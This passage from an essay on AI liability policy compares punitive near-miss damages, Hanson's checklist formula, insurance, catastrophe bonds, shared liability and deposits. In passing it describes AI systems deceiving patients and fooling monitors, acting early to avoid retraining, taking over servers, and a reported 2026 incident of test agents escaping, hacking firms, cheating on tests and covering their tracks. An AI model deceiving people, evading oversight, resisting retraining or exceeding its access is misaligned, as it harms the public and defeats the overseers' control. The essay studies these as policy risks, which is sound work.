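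Weil supposes that 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. It adds the expected harm of $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million per patient. That is 200 times each patient's compensation, a multiple that American courts would be reluctant to allow.

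When victims have different injuries, the court needs a way to divide the money. Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The punitive damages for one plaintiff |
| N | The expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system |
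| CP | The plaintiff's own compensatory damages |
| CT | The total expected harm of the kind that the developer could pay for |
| EP | How much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer makes the plaintiff's injury less likely or less severe |
| EA | The average of that figure across all the injuries the developer could pay for |

EP and EA are elasticities. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. All the patients in the drug trial have the same injury, so EP/EA is 1 and each receives a hundredth of N.

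The elasticities matter if the same system also harms people in a less worrying way. Suppose it also makes ordinary billing mistakes that cost another 100 people $100,000 each. Fixing whatever made it deceive patients would cut the catastrophic risk in proportion, so EP is 1 for the patients. Fixing the billing mistakes would reduce that risk much less, so EP is 0.2 for those victims. The average EP is 0.6. Each patient receives $16.7 million and each billing victim $3.3 million, and the total is still $2 billion.

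### The chance that the near miss never happens

If the near miss was not certain to happen, $2 billion is too little. Suppose the system had only a 10% chance of harming patients in this way. The developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs other people $2 billion. To make the developer pay for the whole risk, the court has to divide the $2 billion by 10%, which gives $20 billion, or $200 million per patient. This is the h/p rule again, with the chance of a near miss as part of p. If only half of near misses led to a successful lawsuit, the award would have to double to $40 billion.

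Whether Weil's formula makes this correction depends on what CT means. He defines it as the total *expected* harm. A 10% chance of $10 million of harm makes CT $1 million, so each patient's share, CP/CT, is a tenth instead of a hundredth, and S rises to $200 million. But later in the article, he describes estimating how much compensable harm the system has "actually done". That would make CT $10 million and leave the award at a tenth of the right amount. The figures in the drug-trial example fit the harm actually done, and would fit the expected harm only if the near miss was certain.

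Defining CT as the harm expected beforehand fits Weil's aims better. He wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. He also says that reducing small harms without reducing the catastrophic risk should not lower expected punitive damages, unless the developer eliminates the small harms entirely. If CT were the harm actually done, a developer could halve its expected punitive damages just by halving the chance of a near miss. But harm expected beforehand is harder to estimate than Weil suggests, because the jury has to decide how likely an accident was already knowing that it happened.

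The correction can also make awards too large to collect. The table uses the same catastrophic risk (a 0.2% chance of $1 trillion in harm) and a developer that can pay at most $20 billion.

| Chance of a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Correct award | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | 50 | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | 5 | $200 billion | $200 million |
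| 0.2% | 1 | $1 trillion | $40 million |

In the last row, near misses are as rare as catastrophes, and the developer expects to pay no more than if the state had waited for the catastrophe.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil writes that punitive damages can cover harms up to the largest insurable loss multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe, so 1,000 near misses would cover harms up to 1,000 times that loss. If the largest insurable loss is $20 billion, 10 near misses per catastrophe would cover harms up to $200 billion. Covering human extinction, valued at $82 quadrillion as before, would take about 4 million. Weil told AXRP that in his full paper he assumed companies could insure losses of up to $1 trillion, and at that limit covering extinction would take 82,000 near misses.

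Near-miss damages therefore cannot make developers pay for the whole risk of extinction unless near misses are extremely common. They could still deter a great deal of risky behavior, because a developer with a 10% chance of losing $20 billion has good reason to be careful, even if the expected loss it imposes on everyone else is larger.

Shavell's considerations favor charging every developer $2 billion on release over charging one in ten of them $20 billion, because more companies can afford the smaller sum and it exposes them to less risk. Waiting until harm occurs normally lets a court measure it instead of predicting it. Under Weil's scheme, however, the court still has to estimate N, but only for systems that fail.

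### Hanson's checklist

Hanson's formula does not require a court to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. It is a response to the "foom" scenario, in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, acquires new aims without its owners noticing, and kills everyone. Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias that many specific things have to happen for the scenario to end this way. For every such disaster, he therefore expects many near misses, such as an AI system that tries to hide its plans and fails. His formula for the damages is:

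D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total the developer owes, and H is the harm the victims suffered. Lawmakers would choose M, a sum of money greater than zero, and F, a number greater than one. N does not have the same meaning as in Weil's formula. Here it is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
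- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose lawmakers set M at $1 million and F at 3. In the drug trial, H is $10 million. The system acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and deceived people, so N is 3. The developer owes $11 million multiplied by 27, or $297 million. If the system had also been improving itself, the developer would owe $891 million. If all eight conditions were met, it would owe about $72 billion.

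M matters when a dangerous incident does little damage. Under Hanson's formula, if an AI system met six of the conditions during a failed escape that did $1,000 of harm, its developer would owe about $730 million. Weil's formula ties punitive damages to the victim's compensation, so the same escape would lead to only $2 million in punitive damages if N were $2 billion, CT were $1 million, and the injury had average elasticity. Hanson's formula seems better here, since a failed escape that hurts hardly anyone can still be a strong warning.

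Hanson looks for a rule that brings large benefits if the risk is high and costs little if it is low, so that policy does not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. His formula partly achieves this. Someone who thinks the foom scenario is absurd should expect few incidents to meet many of the conditions, and so expect developers to pay little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in the scenario, said he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

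Lawmakers would face the same disagreement about risk when choosing M and F. If M stayed at $1 million, F would have to be about 5.7 for the developer in the drug trial to pay about $2 billion, as in Weil's example. One more condition would then raise the payment to $11.6 billion. The system in the example had fooled its monitor, so the parties could easily disagree about whether the monitoring was negligent, and more than $9 billion would depend on the answer.

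Weil made a similar criticism on AXRP. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, and he sees no good reason to weight them equally. He thinks the formula would leave judges and juries with more discretion than Hanson hopes. But he also said a simple rule approximating his own formula would be very useful, and that legislators could write one into a statute.

### How common near misses are

Both formulas fail if developers do not expect near misses. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do enormous harm and get away with it. Weil replied that even a capable system might act too early, because if it waits, its developer may retrain it and change its goals. Such a system might swindle people online for money, or take over the server it runs on, before someone shuts it down.

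Weil adds that the threat of damages can deter developers even if no near miss happens, as long as they think one is likely enough. If the threat worked perfectly, developers would prevent every near miss and courts would award nothing. But he accepts that liability would work badly against dangers that give no warning. For those, he suggests considering a government approval system like the one for new drugs.

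Events in 2026 suggest that at least some kinds of near miss are common. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes how, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards escaped onto the open internet. They hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company, trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that around 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions that nobody had noticed, and Meta disclosed a similar case.

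These incidents weaken the objection that near misses will be rare but do not remove it. A lawsuit requires someone to notice an incident and suffer a loss, and Anthropic's three intrusions had passed unnoticed. More capable systems may also be better at hiding what they do, so near misses could become rarer as the danger grows.

### Preventing the warning without removing the danger

Developers might also prevent near misses without making catastrophes less likely. In the drug trial, a developer could add a filter that blocks deceptive messages to patients but doesn't reduce the system's tendency to deceive. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this.

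The table compares three developers that each risk causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. One column shows what each would expect to pay if the law set a fixed award of $20 billion for every near miss. The last column shows what each would expect to pay if the court instead set the award by dividing that developer's expected harm by its own chance of a near miss, and the developer could pay in full.

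| Developer | Chance of a near miss | Chance of a catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected payment, fixed award | Expected payment, recalculated award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no extra care | 10% | 0.2% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Makes the system safer | 5% | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Only prevents near misses | 5% | 0.2% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

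The fixed award works well when a developer makes its system safer, because the developer's payments fall with the risk and no court has to estimate how safe the system has become. But a developer that only prevents near misses, without reducing the risk of catastrophe, also saves $1 billion under the fixed award. Recalculating the award removes that saving by doubling the award from $20 billion to $40 billion. If the developer can pay only $20 billion, though, it expects to pay $1 billion under either method.

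Weil's main answer to this problem is the elasticity term. He says in a reply to a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the full paper, that the formula should give this term heavy weight. But in the formula as he writes it, EP/EA affects only how the victims share the money. If every injury has an elasticity of 0.2, EP/EA is 1 for each of them, and the developer owes the same total as if every elasticity were 1.

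The same reply suggests a stronger rule, under which victims could get punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent their injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. A developer would then save less by suppressing incidents that reveal little about the larger danger. But it would also pay for less than the whole risk if only those incidents reached court.

Like fines, liability can discourage developers from looking for danger. As one remedy, van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain risks, under which victims would not need evidence of carelessness. Punitive damages would bring back part of the problem, because N depends on what the developer knew or should have known. A test that reveals a danger can therefore raise the award even under strict liability. The same paper also suggests a legal duty to investigate and record risks. This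 would help more, because a developer that ran no tests could not then plead ignorance.

### Juries and regulators

Trout doubts that courts can estimate N well enough. He expects their figures to be ad hoc and to vary widely, so developers would learn little from them about which precautions would lower their bills. Weil expects experts from each side to testify about the risk, as they do in other technical cases, and his proposal requires juries to be right only on average. Dividing by the chance of a near miss makes this harder. If a jury puts N three times too high and the chance of a near miss three times too low, its award will be nine times too large.

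Trout also suggests that developers may find lawyers a safer investment than safety work. With a $20 billion award at stake, a $100 million legal team that cut the chance of losing by 10 percentage points would save its client $2 billion on average. A court could raise the award to offset this, but the award may already be as much as the developer can pay. Trout's fee is better in this respect because a developer would owe it before training a system, without a trial.

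Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably prefer regulation to liability if they had to choose. They point out that someone whose bank password was stolen with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. Weil accepts that courts may be too slow, and so wants legislatures to announce the rules before the first case. Developers could then respond to the threat of liability without waiting for a judgment.

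Another objection is that liability deters only developers who believe their systems are dangerous. Suppose that four developers could each earn $1 billion by releasing a system with a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from each release would be $2 billion, so none of them should release its system. But the developers' own estimates of the chance are 0.05%, 0.15%, 0.25% and 0.35%. Even if a court could collect the full $1 trillion, the developer with the lowest estimate would expect to pay only $500 million, so it would release its system. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

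An act-based charge of $2 billion would stop all four, because what they owe does not depend on what they believe. Shavell's four considerations leave out this important advantage. Weil's answer is to require insurance, so that developers must also satisfy an insurer, who may be more cautious.

Weil told AXRP that some regulations would be worth having as long as they did not displace liability. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, criticises people who support liability for AI companies and then treat it as an argument against regulation. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue against a single liability rule. They would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the use of AI and the kind of harm.

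Van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger case on the risk of catastrophe, where rules requiring precautions should come before near-miss damages. Near-miss damages work best when incidents are frequent, visible and closely related to the larger danger, and when the developer can pay. A rule requiring a cheap precaution can work without any of these conditions. But regulators will not think of every useful precaution, and near-miss damages would give developers a reason to look for the others.

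### Who should receive the money

A developer's incentive depends on how much it pays, not on who receives the money. But in the drug trial, a patient with a $100,000 injury would receive $20.1 million. Payments that large could lead people to join dangerous trials hoping to be hurt. The money would also go to a few patients for a risk that everyone had borne.

In June 2024, Hanson wrote in a note added to his proposal that the victims should get not much more than D and that the rest should go to a "much more diffuse recipient". He presumably meant H, the harm they suffered, since D is the whole award. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) suggests in its abstract that part of the punitive damages go into an AI safety fund.

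The law professor Catherine Sharkey has developed a general theory of such payments. As Truth on the Market's *'Punitive Damages as Societal Damages,' by Catherine M. Sharkey* explains, she separates two functions of punitive damages, which are to punish and to compensate for harm to society that ordinary damages miss. She calls damages for the second purpose "societal damages". A fraud may hurt thousands of people but lead only one of them to sue, and Sharkey objects to giving that person the money for everyone's losses. The alternatives include dividing the award between the plaintiff and the public, and setting up compensation funds. Sharkey (2021) says in *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* that legislatures, courts or the parties to a settlement could create these funds.

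A near miss fits this theory only loosely, because the people outside the case faced a danger but did not suffer the catastrophe. Compensating them individually would be pointless, since $2 billion would come to about 24 cents per person if the danger was worldwide. Spending the money on reducing the risk makes more sense.

Trout would spend the revenue from his fee partly on safety research, using a method called quadratic funding. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds more money to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets nothing from the government, while one that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets another $12 million, for a total of $16 million. This directs more money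 to research that several developers find useful, but it also returns some of the fee to the industry. If a developer gets back a quarter of its fee in research it would otherwise have bought, it effectively pays only three-quarters of the fee.

Giving most of the award to a fund encourages the two sides to settle for too little. Suppose the law lets a patient keep a tenth of the $20 million in punitive damages. If the patient is certain to win at trial, they will receive $2.1 million including compensation, and the developer will pay $20.1 million. Both would do better to settle for $5 million. The fund would then get nothing, and the developer would pay about a quarter of what it should. To prevent this, the law would have to give the fund a share of settlements or let a public official reject those that were too low.

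## When the fine is more than the offender can pay

Near-miss damages are one way to collect from a developer before it causes more harm than it can pay for. Other proposals would make more money available, either from the developer or from somebody else. They all address what economists call the judgment-proof problem. An injurer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it is liable for, so even a very rich company is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

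*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard analysis. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything. A developer worth $500 billion is in the same position if it releases a system with a 0.1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so it expects to pay $500 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

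As a result, the developer spends too little on safety. The table shows three levels of spending (the figures are invented). The last column adds the spending to the expected harm.

| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment | Total cost to developer | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | $5 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
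| $200 million | 0.05% | $2.5 billion | $250 million | $450 million | $2.7 billion |
| $1 billion | 0.01% | $500 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion | $1.5 billion |

The developer spends $200 million, although spending $1 billion would be best for society. It may also release a system that it should have kept back. If the release would earn $1.2 billion, it is not worth the risk, because the total cost is $1.5 billion even with the best precautions. The developer still releases the system because it expects to come out $750 million ahead.

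Shavell found that judgment-proof injurers take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose courts treat the $1 billion of safety work as reasonable care, so that a developer that does it owes nothing after a catastrophe. A developer worth $1.8 trillion would then do the work, because spending only $200 million would cost it $1.1 billion once expected damages are included. Under strict liability, it would spend only $200 million, because the full work would cost it $1.18 billion, including $180 million in expected damages. This counts against Weil's preference for strict liability, but only if courts can tell what reasonable care is. Negligence also gives a careful developer even less reason than strict liability does to hold a system back, just as it gives careful drivers no reason to drive less.

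### What the leading developers could pay

Developers are now worth far more than the $20 billion that the near-miss examples assume they could pay. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). OpenAI's latest private valuation was $730 billion, though in September it was considering a new funding round at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). If each company created a 0.1% chance of $5 trillion in harm, Anthropic would bear up to 30% of the expected harm and OpenAI, at its $730 billion valuation, about 15%.

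Victims would probably collect less than these valuations suggest. A share price reflects profits that investors expect years from now, and a catastrophe could eliminate most of those profits. If customers left and governments shut down its systems, a company worth $1.5 trillion might be worth only $300 billion. Its owners would still lose the whole $1.5 trillion, so they would have just as much reason to avoid the catastrophe, but at most $300 billion of that would go to victims. Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has $6.2 billion of debt and has signed deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years.

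The ceiling exists because shareholders have limited liability. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 can lose at most $83 a share, while paying a $5 trillion judgment in full would cost shareholders about $277 a share. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold a company's owners liable. Shavell notes that this reduces risk if the owners have money at stake and can control what the company does. Those conditions fit a parent company that has put its most dangerous work into a small subsidiary, but not a retired teacher with 50 shares.

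Dividing the harm by the probability of detection makes the fine more likely to exceed what the offender can pay. A developer worth $500 billion could pay for $200 billion of harm if it were certain to be liable. With a 20% chance of having to pay, the fine should be $1 trillion, and the developer can pay only half of it. Its expected fine is then $100 billion, half the harm. The rule works fully only if the harm, h, is no greater than the probability of detection, p, multiplied by the offender's wealth. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticise earlier writers for using the same terms for injurers who escape and injurers who cannot pay. The distinction matters here because a larger fine makes up for a low chance of being caught but not for an offender's inability to pay.

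### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to ban anyone without enough liability insurance from risky activities. After an accident, the insurer pays first, up to the policy's limit, and the injurer pays the rest from its own assets. The law has to require insurance because injurers who couldn't pay for all the harm they cause have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims.

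Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives an example of the benefit of compulsory insurance. A person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires a $500,000 policy, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. The policy can also encourage care. Cutting the chance of harm from 1% to 0.9% would save the person $100 without insurance, but $500 in premiums with it.

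That saving depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is. If it cannot, insurance makes people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot judge how well the utility trains its staff, better training will not lower the premium, and the policy will pay for any accident. Without insurance, the utility would at least have its own $200 million at risk.

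In such cases the state may do better to require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. But this shuts out companies that could easily pay for the expected harm. A chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage may create only $100,000 of expected harm, which an owner with less than a million dollars could pay. Requiring AI developers to hold assets equal to the most damage they could do would shut down all of them.

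Compulsory insurance would strengthen incentives most for small developers. A company worth $1 billion that released the same dangerous system would expect to pay only $1 million. If it had to carry $20 billion of cover, roughly what insurers could feasibly provide, a fair premium would be $20 million. For the developer worth $500 billion, the same policy would raise the expected cost from $500 million to $520 million, still only about a tenth of the expected harm, because the company is worth far more than the policy covers. An insurer's inspections might still make the largest developers safer, but the threat of losing the company would remain a far larger incentive than the premium.

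Developers buy much less than $20 billion of cover. Insurance Journal (2025) cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was significantly lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models. EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data to predict large AI losses. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a captive, an insurer owned by its customer. A captive can keep money out of reach of other creditors, but it doesn't increase the developer's total assets.

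In 2026 insurers began to exclude some AI risks that their ordinary policies might have covered. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three versions, the broadest of which removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a company's general liability policy. The insurer Berkley had introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for other policies, including those that protect directors and officers.

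The exclusions are optional, and in July one of the people who wrote the standard forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to add some AI exclusion to most kinds of policy quickly, but thought some would cover the risk for a higher premium. Existing policies may still cover some losses. For example, Jones Day (2026), a law firm, says a cyber or property policy might cover the failure of a logistics platform that disrupts supply chains.

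These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they show how hard a large insurance requirement would be to meet. If the law required $20 billion of cover and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Hanson's plan to make everyone insure against fines would have the same problem with the largest fines.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors already take on losses from hurricanes and earthquakes that are too large for insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Weil co-wrote, proposes that they do the same for AI. Investors would buy a catastrophe bond, and a separate legal entity would hold their money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors an annual coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster occurred, some or all of the money would pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount.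 Otherwise they would get their money back when the bond ended.

The coupon would vary with an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a much higher return because the risk is new and hard to estimate. An extra return of four to six times the expected loss would bring the coupon to 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise between $350 million and $500 million. The article suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

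Even $5 billion is only a thousandth of a $5 trillion loss. The high coupon partly makes up for this, since developers would pay five to seven times the expected loss on the money raised. If the coupon fell in proportion to the risk, a $500 million bond would reward safety about as much as $3 billion of ordinary insurance. But the reward depends on the index, so a developer that improved its score without making its systems safer would also pay less.

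Someone also has to decide when a disaster has occurred. A court's award of damages would be an accurate trigger for payment, but it could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money sooner, but it might not be a reliable sign of catastrophe. A third option is to pay out when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. Nobody would have to argue about which company was responsible, but careless developers would pass some of their costs to careful ones.

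Investors might also find the bonds unattractive because they could lose money on the bonds and on AI shares at once. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall sharply. The article argues that weak demand would at least suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed, but it could also just mean that investors dislike a risk they cannot estimate.

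### Making rivals pay

A much larger source of money is the rest of the industry. Under a plan in Friedman (2025), *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, the developer at fault would normally pay until it had nothing left, and the other frontier developers would then pay the remainder. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states have a similar arrangement in which surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that fails.

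If four rivals were worth $3.5 trillion between them, they and the developer worth $500 billion could pay for $4 trillion of the $5 trillion harm. Victims would be much better off. But the developer that caused the harm could still lose at most its own $500 billion, so its incentive to take care would not change, and the plan relies on the rivals to make the developer safer.

In the example above, the developer spends $200 million on safety instead of $1 billion. Spending the full $1 billion would cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.05% to 0.01% and its rivals' expected payments by $1.4 billion, but would leave the developer $600 million worse off. The rivals could pay it $1 billion to do the work, and everyone would gain. Friedman expects developers to make agreements of this general kind, by sharing safety tools, accepting outside audits or setting up a joint insurer that charges riskier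 members more. The law might need to exempt such agreements from antitrust rules.

Bargains between rivals can fail, however. Each of the four would prefer the other three to pay, and a developer could demand money for safety work it planned to do anyway. A catastrophe could also sharply reduce the value of every AI company just when payment was due. Like Trout's fee, a formula based on computing power and revenue would give a company little direct reward for care.

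The plan could create moral hazard if rivals started paying before the developer at fault had run out of money. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make that developer pay everything it can first. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or let less scrupulous competitors buy its assets. Alternatively, the rivals could step in earlier with a loan that the company would have to repay.

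### A deposit before release

The government could instead make a developer hand over money before it releases a system. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out how large this deposit would have to be in a race between two developers. The first to deploy an extremely capable system wins a prize worth V, and the other gets nothing. Deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, each developer suffers a loss of D, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

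Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Each developer would rather go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. If the system has a 90% chance of being safe and costs $100 billion to deploy, both will race for any prize worth more than $111 billion. But if each would lose $5 trillion in a catastrophe, deploying makes the two better off in total only if the prize is worth more than $1.22 trillion.

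Suppose a developer forfeits its deposit if its system turns out to be unsafe. The deposit that corrects the incentive is 2D, or $10 trillion. This is twice the amount under the usual rule, because the harm to the other developer is only D. The deposit has to be larger because a developer's own loss does not deter it in this race. The developer expects to suffer that loss even if it waits, since its rival will deploy instead.

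Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit of 2D if D is the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would help. In the example, a $500 billion deposit would raise the prize needed to start the race from $111 billion to $167 billion. Even that deposit would be six times the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in the largest share sale ever.

Tan also proposes that a developer lose its deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. With that trigger, the deposit could be smaller. The calculation of 2D assumes that the developer loses the deposit only when the system is unsafe, which happens one time in ten in the example. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose it, a deposit of $1 trillion would have the same effect as a deposit of $10 trillion lost one time in ten. The effect of this act-based fine would depend on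 how well the certifiers did their job, because a certified developer could get its money back.

The model also assumes that a developer gains no safety by waiting, because its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. If waiting gave the rival time to improve its system, or gave governments time to stop them both, D would matter again. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers are still deciding whether to race. In their model, both can hold back if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first. For developers already in a race, Tan suggests combining deposits with a promise to share the prize. If they split it equally, neither gains by going first.

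### The nuclear precedent

The United States has had a system for paying for nuclear accidents since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It combines private insurance, shared liability and a cap. For an accident that did $100 billion of damage, the money would come from these sources:

| Order | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's private insurer | $500 million |
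| Second | The operators of all the country's large reactors, up to about $166 million for each of roughly 95 reactors | About $16 billion |
| After that | Nobody, unless Congress votes for more money | About $84 billion |

The strongest argument for the act is that it secures compensation. Victims of a moderately bad accident would not have to wait for a bankruptcy court to divide the utility's assets, and victims of a large release of radiation would not have to prove negligence. Insurers paid roughly $70 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no accident has yet required the second layer.

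Sharing the cost also gives operators a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. This gives some support to Friedman's plan, although the operators also feared that another accident would turn the public and the government against all of them.

The act does much less to make an operator pay for the danger it creates. If a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $100 billion accident, the expected harm is $10 million, but the operator's expected share of the second layer is only about $16,600. The operator also pays insurance premiums and could lose its plant, but operators of other reactors would pay the same second-layer charge.

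Weil argues that this makes the act a poor model for AI. In his view, the main purpose of making developers liable for a catastrophe is to change what they do beforehand, and a cap removes the incentive to prevent any harm above it. The wealth of the leading developers strengthens his argument. A cap makes little difference to a small utility that an accident would bankrupt anyway. But if a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, a $16 billion cap would reduce its expected payment from $1.5 billion to $16 million. Nuclear operators also need licences and have to follow detailed federal safety rules, so preventing accidents depends much less on liability.

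Supporters of the act have a good point about compensation, but victims can be compensated quickly without a cap. The government could pay them at once and then recover as much as possible from the developer, or it could charge developers in advance, as Trout proposes. The original case for the nuclear cap was that companies would not build reactors without it, but AI developers have invested hundreds of billions of dollars without one.

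### Prison, safety rules and licences

If an offender cannot pay a large enough fine, the state can use a penalty that does not depend on wealth, such as prison. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should generally raise fines as far as it can before it turns to prison. A fine only transfers money, while a prison sentence harms the prisoner and costs taxpayers money. Prison can still be worthwhile when the harm is very large. Executives also cannot avoid it by letting their company go bankrupt.

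But the threat of prison after a catastrophe is weak for the same reason as the threat of damages. A 0.1% chance of a 20-year sentence amounts to an expected sentence of about a week. A 20% chance of a one-year sentence for lying to a regulator about a safety test amounts to 73 days. So it would usually be better to punish executives for specific dangerous acts than to wait for the harm. In a large company, it is also easier to prove who signed a false report than who caused a catastrophe.

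The state can also fall back on safety rules. In the example at the start of this section, a rule could require the $1 billion of safety work. But Shavell points out that the regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring, and that a company that follows the rules does not pay for the danger that remains. A developer that would earn $1.2 billion from the release could do the required work, expect to pay another $50 million in damages, and still make $150 million. Society would lose $300 million, because the work and the remaining expected harm together cost $1.5 billion.

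A regulator that licenses releases could refuse this one, but it would have to know how much the release was worth. It could instead require the safety work and charge a $500 million fee for the expected harm that remained. The developer would then face a total cost of $1.5 billion and decide not to release the system.

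## Insured fines that are paid to informers

A licence or a safety rule has little effect if nobody notices when a company breaks it. Hanson's fine-insured bounty scheme is meant to solve both this problem and the judgment-proof problem. Private hunters earn a bounty for proving an offence, and an insurer guarantees the fine.

Hanson describes the scheme in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* and in a set of slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*. He would apply it to all criminal law. The public would still decide which acts are crimes, and courts would still decide who is guilty, but private parties would do most of the rest:

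1. The public sets a fine and a bounty for each offence.
2. Everyone takes out insurance against fines, for at least a few million dollars.
3. Insurers and clients agree on premiums, on how the insurer will supervise the client, and on what happens to the client after a conviction.
4. Bounty hunters look for offences at their own expense. The first to prove one in court collects the bounty.
5. The offender's insurer pays the fine, which helps to fund the bounty and compensate any victim.

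Only people without insurance would face an official punishment other than a fine. But clients could agree to harsh punishments and close supervision in return for a lower premium. *Who Vouches For You?*, another of Hanson's posts, mentions prison, torture or exile after a conviction, as well as curfews, ankle bracelets and letting the insurer read the client's emails. An AI developer's insurer might ask to inspect the developer's training runs.

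The fine determines how hard the insurer and client try to prevent an offence, and the bounty determines how hard other people look for it. If the fine rises from $10 million to $20 million and the bounty stays at $2 million, the insurer has reason to watch its client more closely, but bounty hunters have no reason to search harder. Hanson also suggests a bounty that grows with the time since the offence, so that the public pays less for easy cases than for difficult ones.

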